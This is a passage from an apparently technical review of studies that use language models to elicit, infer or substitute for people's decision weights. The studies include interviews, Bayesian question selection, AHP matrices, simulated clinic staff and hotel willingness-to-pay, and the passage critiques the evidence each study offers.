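Jovine and colleagues tested the method on three sets of flights, a set of headphones and nearly 5,000 university exam timetables. For each decision, one person with experience of the task wrote down their priorities and ranked between 12 and 100 of the options. The baselines were a random pick and an equally weighted sum of the standardized attributes. LISTEN-U did best on the exam timetables and well on the headphones and one set of flights. On the other two sets of flights, it did little or no better than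 equal weights.

Strict limits probably explain much of that failure. In one of the two unsuccessful flight searches, the traveller ruled out tickets above 400 dollars and Friday departures before 12:30 p.m., and a weighted sum can't represent such cut-offs. When Jovine and colleagues added strict limits to the headphone description, LISTEN-U's results got worse too. Their other method, LISTEN-T, uses no weights. Instead, the model picks one option from each of several random batches, then chooses among those picks. LISTEN-T performed well with the strict limits and beat both baselines throughout.

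The researchers also ran the methods without the user's paragraph. For headphones, LISTEN-U did much worse without it. For the exam timetables, one of the two language models did about as well either way, since the attribute definitions already imply that students should have fewer clashing exams. That model's good timetable result is therefore weak evidence that it can turn a particular person's words into weights.

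### Interviewing the user

A written description can also be wrong. In one experiment, a participant wrote that valid email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could get better information by asking questions, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE).

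One study recruited 388 people and gave each of them five minutes to convey their preferences about news articles, email addresses or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. In the interviews, GPT-4 wrote each question based on the conversation so far. Depending on the group, it asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up examples for the person to judge. GPT-4 then read the transcript and estimated how likely the person was to say yes to each new example in a set. It never produced weights, so nobody could inspect the trade-offs behind its predictions.

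The main baseline was a paragraph that people wrote without an interview. By the end of the five minutes, the interviews had led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the researchers also gave credit for learning quickly. The differences were statistically significant only for some comparisons about articles and email addresses. For articles, two more baselines had people label either random examples or examples that a program had chosen for variety. Open-ended interviews did significantly better than both.

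People found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph. To check whether talking to the model had changed what people wanted, Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph. They found no such effect.

GPT-4 had instructions to ask informative questions but no way of calculating which questions were informative. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model to calculate this. In the paper's system, OPEN, GPT-4 first lists ten features of news articles that might matter to readers, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. OPEN assumes that each feature has a weight of unknown size and sign, and allows a wider spread of possible weights for the features GPT-4 ranked higher.

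The program then looks for the most useful comparison between two kinds of article, each with two of the ten features. GPT-4 puts the comparison into ordinary language and adds an example of each kind. After the reader answers, the program uses the logit model to update the probabilities of different weights, then looks for the next question.

It measures usefulness by expected information gain:

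EIG = H(θ) − Σ P(y) H(θ | y),

where θ stands for the weights, y for a possible answer, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The sum covers all the possible answers. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit. If, as in the earlier example, the flood stakeholder's weight on homes is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55, asking them to choose between A and B removes 0.94 bits on average when they answer very consistently (k = 100), but only 0.07 bits when k is 10. A comparison in which the gap in value is the same under both weights removes nothing, even if the answer is hard to predict.

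Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on about 40 people in each of six groups, who answered questions for five minutes and then chose between the two articles in each of 15 pairs from the New York Times. The baselines were open-ended questions from GPT-4, comparisons that GPT-4 chose without any calculation, and OPEN's own comparisons shown as raw lists of features. OPEN's accuracy rose more over the interview than any baseline's. People did much worse with the raw lists, so the wording mattered as well as the choice of question.

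When GPT-4 predicted readers' choices from their answers to OPEN's questions, it did worse than the statistical model with its explicit weights. This suggests that GPT-4 was better at wording questions than at tracking how much each feature mattered. One reader complained that the chatbot in the open-ended interviews behaved "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Other researchers have since trained language models to imitate Bayesian methods, so that the models produce better questions without a separate program.

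### Starting with an interview and learning from choices

OPEN starts from GPT-4's estimate of what readers in general care about. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) bases the starting estimate on the individual user instead. In its system for people looking for a flat, a language model interviews the user and returns limits, such as the highest acceptable rent, along with either a set of weights or a ranking of the features.

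If the model returns a ranking, the program draws the weights at random. The weight on feature i comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of

(sᵢ² / largest s²) × (1 / rᵢ),

where sᵢ² is how much the feature varies across the flats and rᵢ is its rank. With equal variation, the top feature's weight has four times the variance of the fourth feature's. The program uses the weights to answer five comparisons between flats on the user's behalf, and fits a first model of the user's preferences to those answers. The user then answers 25 more comparisons, and the program updates the model after each one. The final model is a flexible function instead of a weighted sum, so the weights only provide the starting point.

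The researchers tested the system on listings from Madrid, with language models playing four types of tenant, such as a student who wants low rent. No real tenants took part. The baseline was a fixed set of weights that the researchers wrote by hand and used for every tenant. The table shows how often each version, after all the comparisons, correctly predicted which of two flats a simulated tenant would prefer; guessing would give 0.5.

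| Starting estimate | Share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Weights stated by the language model | 0.488 |
| Fixed weights for everyone | 0.605 |
| Weights drawn from the language model's ranking | 0.613 |

The weights that the language model stated directly were such a poor starting point that 25 answers could not make up for them. Eichelbeck and colleagues report that the ranking gave 25 per cent better accuracy than these stated weights, but its lead over the fixed weights was 0.008, with a margin of error of 0.024 on each figure. They suspect the fixed weights did well because all four simulated tenants wanted low rent, which real tenants might not want to the same degree.

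The formula also leaves out the direction of each preference. Every weight has a mean of 0, so a single draw for someone who ranks rent first is as likely to favour high rents as low ones. The limits from the interview may make up for some of this, but the version with fixed weights didn't use them, so the small lead doesn't establish that the ranking itself was useful.

### Showing people what their choices imply

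OPEN and the housing system collect words first and choices second. Wojtowicz and colleagues start with people's choices, then ask them to correct what the program has inferred. Choices are hard to interpret because two options usually differ in many ways. In their example, a student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably did so for its small classes, not because it comes earlier in the alphabet, but a standard statistical model has no reason to favour either explanation.

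Their method uses a language model to work out the plausible reasons in advance:

1. The program takes pairs of options, some similar and some very different, and the language model writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. The model groups the reasons into a few dimensions and describes the two ends of each. For films, the ten dimensions included emotional depth, action and humour.
3. The model compares pairs of options on each dimension, and the program converts the answers into a score for every option.
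4. A separate model represents each option's text as a list of 4,096 numbers. The program finds the combination of these numbers that best predicts the scores on each dimension, so it can also score new options.

When a person chooses between two options, the program records how the options differ on the ten dimensions. It then shows the person statements about the three dimensions with the largest differences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". In one version, people can keep or remove each statement. In the other, they can move it to any of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love".

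If the flood stakeholder chose A over B, the program would infer that they value low cost and the wetland but care little about homes, because A is better on cost and wetland and worse on homes. It would be wrong about homes, which have the stakeholder's largest weight but were outweighed by cost and wetland together in this comparison. The stakeholder could correct the mistake immediately, while a program that learned only from choices would need more choices to correct it.

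To combine the choices with the corrections, the program finds the coefficients θ that minimize

−Σ log σ((2yₜ − 1) uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

Here uₜ is the list of differences between the two options in choice t, and yₜ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 if they chose the second. The function σ turns a difference in value into a probability, as in the logit model, so the first term is large when θ makes the person's choices improbable. The second term keeps the coefficients small. The third pulls them towards θ̄, which summarizes the person's corrections. Each level stands for a number, and the program averages these numbers over the times it showed the dimension, counting a removed statement as 0.

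With no choices, the solution is θ = μθ̄/(λ + μ). If μ is much larger than λ, this is almost exactly θ̄, which is what the person said about themselves. Each choice adds to the first term, so the choices count for more as they accumulate. If μ is 0, the corrections have no effect.

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses before running two experiments. In one, 450 people read everyday moral dilemmas and chose the more ethical or understandable action. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices after five practice rounds. About a third saw no statements, a third could keep or remove them, and a third could change their level. The program predicted each choice from the same person's other 19, with values of λ and μ that the researchers had chosen using other participants' data.

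| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten discovered dimensions against ten random ones, without corrections | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing statements against no corrections | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing the level against no corrections | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points, and all are statistically significant except the −0.7. The two kinds of correction start from the discovered dimensions, so their gains add to those in the first row.

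Random dimensions are a weak baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which options vary most, without a language model to find or name them. The discovered dimensions gave more accurate predictions than this technique on the dilemmas, but only about equally accurate ones on films. For films, then, the advantage of using the language model was that it made the dimensions readable.

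The corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. Their benefit also depended on μ, which sets how much influence they have. During the sessions on moral dilemmas, the program used a μ of 2, which proved too high. The gains in the table come from a later analysis, which usually selected a value between 0.01 and 1. Anyone using the method for a new kind of decision would need a pilot study to set μ.

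People's approval of a summary was a poor guide to its accuracy. Film viewers could keep or remove statements about their tastes, and they clearly preferred the summary that used these corrections, but it predicted their choices no better than the one that didn't.

An analyst cannot yet compare the coefficients with elicited weights, because the coefficients can be negative and a dimension such as emotional depth has no natural unit or range. The town could avoid both problems by scoring homes, cost and wetland on its own ranges, using those scores in place of the discovered dimensions, and then dividing each coefficient by the total.

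### When the model answers the elicitation questions

An analyst can also have the language model answer a classical question based on what the person has written. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, did this with the standard question about gambles. They asked 781 people who do paid online tasks to describe the tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would pick for them. These people then ranked 50 tasks that paid 10 to 20 dollars an hour and took 5 to 45 minutes.

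The task that a person ranked first got a utility of 1. The language model read the description, picked the task that suited the person least and gave it a utility of 0. It then answered the gamble question for each of the other tasks, with these two as the best and worst outcomes. This produces a utility for each whole task rather than a weight on pay or length, but an analyst could estimate those weights by fitting an additive model to the 50 utilities.

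The model's order matched people's rankings much better than random orders did, but those rankings may not have been a reliable standard. Fully sorting a random list of 50 tasks takes about 39 moves. People's final lists were only about 19 moves from their random starting order, so much of the middle of each list was probably still random. The rankings of people who moved more tasks were closer to the model's, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from careless ranking.

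Rusak and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They simulated markets in which 50 people competed for the 50 tasks, and assigned the tasks in three ways:

- People spent equal budgets of pretend money on chances of getting tasks, according to the utilities from the language model.
- People took turns in random order, and each got the best remaining task in their own ranking.
- Each person applied for one task, and a lottery decided between people who had applied for the same one.

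Two days later, 704 of the participants came back and chose between the tasks that the three procedures had assigned them, without knowing which procedure had assigned each task. When people in the market had different tastes, about 45 per cent chose the task they had applied for and 35 per cent chose the one from their ranking. When tastes were similar and competition was strong, the task based on the model's utilities became more popular.

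Rusak and colleagues conclude that people prefer the model-based tasks when competition is strong, but the most popular tasks in those markets came from people's own rankings. Each procedure also used different information about preferences, so the test can't separate the quality of the utilities from the quality of the procedure that used them.

Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, applied a similar idea to university courses. Some business schools ask students to fill in a form with a value for each course and for pairs of courses that go well or badly together. Students make mistakes on the form, and an existing system corrects some of them by asking students to compare pairs of timetables. Soumalias and colleagues instead had each student write one description, which a language model used to answer about 300 comparisons.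 The program used these answers and the form to estimate how much the student valued each possible timetable.

The students were simulated. A language model received each one's true numerical values and wrote a description that left out the numbers. Compared with the timetable a student would have received from the form alone, the new method raised the timetable's value by 19.3 per cent on average, and 74 per cent of students got a better one. The existing system raised it by 14.2 per cent with 20 comparisons that the simulated students answered themselves.

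The language model chose the right timetable in 72 per cent of comparisons when it was told to go through the student's preferences step by step. Without this instruction, its accuracy fell to 60 per cent and the gain was no longer significant. Because so many answers are wrong, the method needs a large number of them and a way of fitting that is less sensitive to errors. Soumalias and colleagues prove that if more than half of the answers are right, the student's true values minimize the program's measure of error. But with a limited number of answers, getting more than half right isn't enough. When they simulated a model with 55 per cent accuracy, students got timetables worth 14 per cent less than those from the form alone.

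These results probably overstate how useful real students' descriptions would be, because a real student doesn't have a complete table of values to write from and may forget something important. They probably also understate what newer models can do, since most of the experiments used a small model from 2024, and a brief trial of a stronger one gave an accuracy of over 80 per cent. Soumalias and colleagues also report that accuracy can fall when a comparison depends on a numerical trade-off, which is the kind of judgement that weights express.

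### Comparison with the classical methods

None of these seven studies gave the same people both a language-model interview and swing weighting, AHP or trade-off questions. Handa and colleagues came closest, by asking readers to rank the ten features of news articles by importance and turning each ranking into weights with two simple formulas. These weights predicted the readers' choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned from their answers. Handa and colleagues conclude that people's own rankings are a poor guide to their preferences.

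That conclusion is too broad. The readers ranked features by importance but didn't rate how far apart they were. Decision analysts have warned against asking about importance in this way for decades. OPEN's weights could also be negative, but a ranking by importance doesn't show whether a reader seeks out political news or avoids it. Readers might have done better if they had rated specified changes in the features, as in swing weighting.

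Rusak and colleagues could have run a direct trial by putting a few of the gamble questions to the participants as well as to the model. The gains in these studies show that interviews and corrections can improve on unaided descriptions or on choices alone. Without such a trial, we don't know whether five minutes of conversation with a language model gives better weights than five minutes of swing questions, or whether the two would give the same person similar weights.

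## What happens when a language model answers in the stakeholder's place?

A language model can also supply weights without hearing from the person. The analyst gives it a role such as "patient", a short profile, or only a description of the decision, and it answers the weighting questions. This takes seconds and requires no interview. But the answers may be inconsistent, so that no set of weights describes them, or they may be consistent but not match the person's preferences. Researchers can test for inconsistency without involving any people, and have studied it more.

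### Three roles rate a clinic's objectives

Boresta and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that runs on a local computer, play three staff members at an outpatient clinic. In the prompts, the intake agent's priority was seeing patients promptly, the provider agent's was keeping the workload manageable, and the scheduler agent's was making good use of the clinic's capacity. Each agent rated, from 1 to 9, the importance of patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime.

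The agents did this for ten invented clinics under four conditions: an ordinary session, one with 25 to 40 minutes added to the average wait, one running late with more overtime expected, and a prompt with no clinic description. Including repeats, they gave 2,400 responses.

Describing longer waits raised the agents' rating for waiting time by 0.59 points on average, and describing the late session raised their rating for overtime by 2.51. Boresta and colleagues expected these increases and count them as a sign of reliability. In an additive model, though, a weight should change only if the range of possible outcomes changes or the value function isn't a straight line. The agents rated importance rather than swings, so their ratings may have reflected which problem was most urgent that day.

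To measure differences between roles, the researchers took the weight each agent gave its own objective and subtracted the average weight the other two agents gave that objective. If the provider agent gave overtime, its own objective, a weight of 0.40 and the others gave it 0.30 and 0.34, the difference would be 0.08. All 12 differences, one for each of the three agents in each of four conditions, were clearly positive. This test was easy to pass because the role descriptions already pointed each agent towards its own objective.

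### What deliberation did to the roles

The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's scores, and in a second they also exchanged short justifications and objections. A third version used no language model and moved every score 35 per cent of the way towards the group average in each round.

| Procedure | Role difference clearly positive | Unclear | Clearly reversed |
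|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exchanging arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Mechanical averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A reversed difference means, for example, that the provider agent ended up giving overtime less weight than its colleagues. Real colleagues might also drop some priorities after a good discussion, but persuasion should bring them closer together. In the late sessions, the typical distance between an agent's weights and the group average instead roughly doubled, from 0.022 to 0.045 after the agents exchanged scores and to 0.043 after they exchanged arguments.

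The agents also became less responsive to the clinic's situation. They gave waiting extra weight when waits were long, but this extra weight fell by half after they exchanged scores and by two-thirds after they exchanged arguments. In the later rounds, the agents cited another agent's argument in 96 per cent of valid responses. But in the sessions with long waits, only 9 per cent of valid responses listed the average wait as a fact the agent had used.

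Mechanical averaging preserved all 12 differences because it shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their order. Boresta and colleagues describe a similar earlier procedure by Vahidnia, in which several copies of a language model act as experts and propose weights. The procedure removes outliers and moves the rest towards the overall average until a measure of agreement between the experts settles.

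Agreement produced in this way is not evidence that the weights are right. The flood residents' weight on homes is 0.70 and the treasurer's is 0.30. If each weight moved 35 per cent of the way to their average in each of three rounds, the weights would end at 0.555 and 0.445. The residents and the treasurer would appear to nearly agree, although neither had heard from the other.

Boresta and colleagues also checked whether the variation in weights affected a decision. For a session with seven patients and 120 possible timetables, they chose a timetable with each of two rules. The first used the average weights. The second, a robust rule, allowed each weight to lie anywhere between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the agents' answers and picked the timetable with the best worst case.

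The average weights and the robust rule led to different timetables in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the weights from the argument version for late sessions, the average weights gave a timetable with 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime, while the robust rule gave one with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. The robust rule protects the clinic against variation in the model's answers, but nobody knows whether real patients' and doctors' weights fall within the range of those answers.

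### Choices that follow the order of the options

In a second study, Boresta and colleagues had two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, play a patient, a physician and an operations manager, and inferred weights from their choices between emergency department plans. The 11 plans came from an earlier simulation. In any pair of them, the plan with the shorter average wait kept the minor injuries unit open for more hours.

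The researchers fitted the logit model, including a term for position, to the agents' choices on 24 pairs of plans, then used it to predict their choices on the other 31. They compared its Brier score with that of a rule based only on which plan came first. They also added five pairs in which one plan was better on both objectives, and showed each pair in both orders.

| Model and role | Weight on waiting (95% interval) | Improvement in Brier score over order alone (95% interval) | Same plan chosen in both orders | Better plan chosen, out of 10 |
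|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B patient | 0.70 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.006 (−0.003 to 0.018) | 26% | 7 |
| 9B physician | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.002 (−0.001 to 0.006) | 19% | 9 |
| 9B operations | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.002 (−0.011 to 0.017) | 23% | 8 |
| 27B patient | 0.75 (0.71 to 1.00) | 0.075 (0.032 to 0.119) | 35% | 10 |
| 27B physician | 0.72 (0.67 to 1.00) | 0.009 (−0.030 to 0.048) | 29% | 10 |
| 27B operations | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.80) | 0.071 (0.033 to 0.109) | 61% | 10 |

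Waiting times and opening hours clearly improved the predictions in only two of the six combinations, those where the 27B model answered as the patient and as the operations manager. The 9B model sometimes chose a plan that was worse on both measures, and each time the better plan was listed second. The 27B model never did this, but in the ordinary pairs it picked the first plan 69 to 82 per cent of the time.

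Asking the same question again would not have revealed the problem, because a model that always picked the first option would give the same answer every time. When the agents saw a pair a second time in the same order, they repeated their choice in 75 to 90 per cent of cases.

Even the better results leave the weights uncertain. The intervals for the three 27B roles overlap, so the study doesn't show that the patient cares more about waiting than the operations manager does. For the operations manager, the best plan changes when the weight on waiting passes 0.658. The fitted weight was 0.645, while the average over simulated repetitions of the study was 0.662, so the two estimates lead to different best plans.

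When the 9B model answers as the patient or the physician, the interval for the weight runs from 0 to 1. This allows every possible weight, so a robust rule selects the same plan whatever the model answered.

Boresta and colleagues tested small, compressed models with their reasoning mode turned off. They tried the 27B model only after seeing the 9B results, and it did better on most of the tests. Their results are a good reason to test any model before using the weights it gives the objectives, but they are weak evidence of how the strongest models would do.

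### Are stronger models consistent?

Larger models do pass more of these tests. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose hotel rooms for a user. The small models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, often picked the first room regardless of its features, or made choices that implied a preference for higher prices.

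Three larger models gave more usable answers. The researchers measured how well a logit model explained their choices with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the room features explain none of the choices and 1 if they explain all of them. It was 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the rooms still affected all three models' choices somewhat. Swapping the two rooms raised the extra amount GPT-4o would pay for a harbour view from 116 to 365 Hong Kong dollars.

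In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans the same choices between life stories. When a choice was repeated, GPT-5.4's answers were more consistent than people's, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.49. But the order of the stories affected GPT-5.4 about five times as strongly as people, and in the opposite direction. When the model reasoned before answering, the order effect was 1.7 times as strong as in people and in the same direction.

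Close choices reveal the most about weights, but they are also the most affected by the order of the options. In a preliminary test with GPT-4o, Abdel Haq and colleagues found that swapping the order of the stories changed the model's reported probability of choosing a story by about 11 per cent on average when it was at least 80 per cent certain, and by about 28 per cent when it was less than 60 per cent certain.

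Economists have a more general test of consistency, based on revealed preference. A person passes if their choices never form a cycle, unlike those of Morton's drinker of tea, coffee and hot chocolate. The same test applies when people divide a budget between goods at different prices.

Language models have done well on tests of consistency. Reusens and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which ChatGPT's budget decisions were more coherent than people's, and 2025 work by Liu and colleagues in which models chose more consistently in tasks resembling gambles. They also cite Goli and Singh, who found in 2024 that language models favored earlier rewards over later ones more than people did. A model's choices can therefore be very consistent and still differ from the ones people would make.

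A model can also pass the test without making any trade-offs. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, it chose the cheaper room every time. These choices are never circular, but they imply that no view, breakfast or free cancellation is worth even one extra dollar, which is unlikely to be true of many students.

### Filling in an AHP matrix

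The analytic hierarchy process measures consistency with the consistency ratio, which should be no more than about 0.10. In an experiment in *CritLens*, GPT-5.2 chose criteria for 20 decisions in areas such as travel, health and finance, and compared them in pairs. Of the 117 matrices it filled in, 67 (57.3 per cent) met the limit. The average ratio was 0.105 and the highest was 0.404.

An algorithm then adjusted the comparisons as little as possible until all 117 matrices passed, which lowered the average ratio to 0.007. No user took part in the experiment, so the algorithm made the comparisons consistent without any evidence of what anyone wanted.

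Any set of weights can pass the consistency test. If the analyst sets each entry in the matrix to the ratio of two weights, the consistency ratio is exactly 0. This is true of the flood residents' weights of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and also of the treasurer's weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. If a model playing the residents produced the treasurer's weights this way, it would still pass. The town would then choose scheme A instead of B, and the residents would lose 0.239 of overall value.

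A model that works from general knowledge can also leave out an objective, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. In one case study in *CritLens*, a procurement manager was choosing printers for remote workers. GPT-5.2's criteria didn't include whether the print heads clogged, a problem the manager found in customers' reviews. Adding this criterion moved the second-ranked printer to first place.

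In another case, an expert choosing hotels for a business trip deleted four of the model's criteria, including distance to meetings, because no review mentioned them. The hotels were hard to score on criteria the reviews didn't cover, but distance could still matter to the travellers.

### Comparisons with expert judgements

In September 2026, Han and colleagues published a benchmark that compares how language models and people apply AHP to the same legal questions. The people were law master's students working in pairs. For each question, they listed criteria, compared them and reached a decision. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent, so people also find AHP difficult.

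GPT-4o-mini did best of the four models tested, matching the students' decisions on 80 per cent of questions when a single prompt covered the whole procedure and 61 per cent when it worked through the steps in separate turns. But a language model acting as judge found that the separate turns produced the criteria closest to the students' in 40 of 75 cases, compared with 13 for the single prompt. So if a model's decisions resemble an expert's, that is weak evidence that it reached them for similar reasons.

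The gains from AHP were also small and uneven. On 60 of the questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy against the original answers rose from 73.3 per cent without AHP to 78.3 per cent with the single prompt, a difference of three questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 68.3 to 53.3 per cent with the same prompt.

The benchmark compares criteria and decisions but not weights. Its questions, such as whether a contract falls under common law or commercial law, also have accepted answers. The town's question is different because two well-informed people can want different things from a flood scheme.

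Older accuracy figures have similar limits. In *One for All*, Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025) asked models to grade suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both already old, were right about 60 per cent of the time, and about 70 per cent when given worked examples or told to reason step by step. Training small open models on examples raised accuracy to about 95 per cent.

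These figures measure how well the models graded the options, not whether they chose good weights. For suppliers, the researchers set the weights separately with AHP. The four shipping methods got the same weights as the four main criteria (56.50, 26.22, 11.75 and 5.53 per cent), so the same pattern of comparisons probably produced both. The trained models learned to reproduce judgements that someone had already made.

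### Paying for a better hotel room

The hotel study allows a more direct comparison with people because it measures exchange rates. Reusens and colleagues gave each model 240 choices between two rooms that differed in price and six other features. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the model's willingness to pay for that feature. The human figures come from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues, which used the same features for a medium-sized hotel in Hong Kong.

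| Extra payment per night, HK$ | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

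All three models valued club access and cancellation much more than people did, and the view much less. Gemini came closest to the human figures for club access and cancellation. Adjusting for inflation did not change the pattern. Reusens and colleagues treat the human figures as a reference for scale rather than the right answers, because the data come from one hotel and are more than ten years old.

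Prices ranged from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars and floors from the 10th to the 26th. Converting the payments into weights with straight-line value functions gives price a weight of 0.44 for both Gemini and the people. But people give 0.21 to the view and 0.12 to the club, while Gemini gives them 0.07 and 0.23. A researcher who compared only the price weights would miss this disagreement.

How the prompt described each feature had a large effect. When the prompt did not explain that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's willingness to pay for the club fell from $1,874 to $864. A guest who didn't know that breakfast was included might reasonably pay less too.

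The results of the reverse test are harder to defend. When the researchers added that the harbour view included beautiful sunsets and boats belonging to very famous people, Gemini's payment for the view almost doubled, and those of GPT-4o and Llama more than quadrupled. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions of its most profitable extras.

Other changes to the prompt's wording had little effect on Gemini's payments, but they made Llama's vary so much that some became negative.

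### Adding information about the user

A travel assistant would usually have some information about its user, so Reusens and colleagues added a user profile or some of the user's past choices to the prompt. Both changed the amounts the models would pay, often by far too much.

In the human study, business travellers would pay about 25 per cent more than leisure travellers for each feature, which corresponds to a weight on price of about 0.40 for business travellers and 0.45 for leisure travellers. With the student profile, price alone determined Gemini's choices, so the weight on price was effectively 1. With a business profile, the weight on price was about 0.009, and Gemini would pay 92,562 dollars a night for access to the club.

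The profiles were themselves extreme. The student wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible". The business traveller's company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. A person who followed the second instruction literally would also ignore the price. The models seem to have treated a brief description as a rule, although most real users would still make some trade-offs.

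Past choices had a similar effect. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the models paid 6 to 10 times as much for the club as they had originally. Each choice shows only that the better room was worth its extra cost to the user. Three such choices are therefore compatible with a wide range of weights, including quite moderate ones, and a careful analyst would not rule any of them out.

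Giving a model both a profile and a set of choices sometimes helped. With the student profile alone, Llama's payments for a better view, a higher floor and club access were all negative. Adding three choices of the cheaper room made every payment positive and brought several closer to those of leisure travellers. But with the same combination, GPT-4o's payments for a higher floor and a better minibar were negative. Gemini's responses to the business profile and three expensive choices implied a preference for higher prices, so the researchers could not calculate meaningful payments.

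### Choosing between two lives

The best evidence that a strong model can reproduce people's trade-offs comes from the life-story study. Each of its 28 basic stories tells a person's life in a few paragraphs, covering work, family, hobbies and death. Abdel Haq and colleagues randomly varied details such as income and age at death, then asked people which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. The sample, weighted to match the US adult population, contained 29,748 choices from 2,907 people. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same choices and told it to answer as an adult American.

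The researchers collected the model's answers before publishing any of the human results, so it could not have learned them from the paper. They then estimated how much income each basic story was worth, apart from the details they had varied. GPT-5.4's values for the 28 stories closely followed people's, with an R² of 0.84. The slope was 1.00, so the two sets of values were also on the same scale.

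The match was less close for single attributes, only two of which had human values precise enough to compare. Relative to income, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life 44 per cent more than people did, and avoiding hardship at work 32 per cent less. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the margin of error was wide, and the true gap for a longer life could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 90 per cent.

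Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at matching these exchange rates. With reasoning, its value for a longer life was 126 per cent above people's, and its value for avoiding hardship was 75 per cent above. A high score for predicting choices therefore doesn't guarantee accurate weights. Newer models don't always do better either, since the older GPT-4o's value for a longer life was only 5 per cent below people's.

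### Why matching the average is not enough

Abdel Haq and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another respondent's did. The researchers warn against concluding that the model knows people better than they know each other. Individual people sometimes answer carelessly and have unusual tastes, whereas the model gives steady answers that reflect what most people prefer.

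To separate these effects, the researchers assumed that people sometimes answer at random and otherwise follow a fixed preference. If a person answers at random with probability ν, the correlation between their answers to the same question on two occasions is (1 − ν)². The observed correlation was 0.489, so ν is 1 − √0.489, or about 0.30. Different people's answers to the same question had a correlation of only 0.217. Random answers alone can't explain this gap, so people must also have had different preferences. The researchers estimated that on a typical pair of stories, 80 per cent of people truly preferred one life and 20 per cent the other.

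These estimates also show how well different predictors could do. The figures for perfect knowledge below assume a predictor that never answers at random.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Another respondent | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| Perfect knowledge of what most people prefer | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks earlier | 74% |
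| Perfect knowledge of that person's preference | 85% |

GPT-5.4 is already close to the 71 per cent accuracy it would reach by always choosing the majority's preference. The researchers estimate that it identified that preference in 86 per cent of pairs when answering directly and 92 per cent when reasoning first. To get from 71 to 85 per cent, it would need to know how a particular person differs from the majority. Without that knowledge, it would predict well for people with typical tastes but repeatedly misrepresent someone like the treasurer in a town where most people think like the residents.

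Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then adding the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and long life. When the model answered directly, the correlation between its choices and the person's rose from 0.326 without any of this information to 0.330 with the demographic details and 0.356 with the attitude answers as well. When the model reasoned before answering, the correlation rose from 0.356 to 0.360 and then fell to 0.331.

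The information affected the model's choices, which changed more than they did when it simply answered again, but overall they became no closer to the person's choices. The attitude questions may partly explain this. People rated the importance of statements such as "Living a long life is very important to me" from 0 to 10, without considering specific amounts. None of the eight questions asked how much income the person would give up for another year of life.
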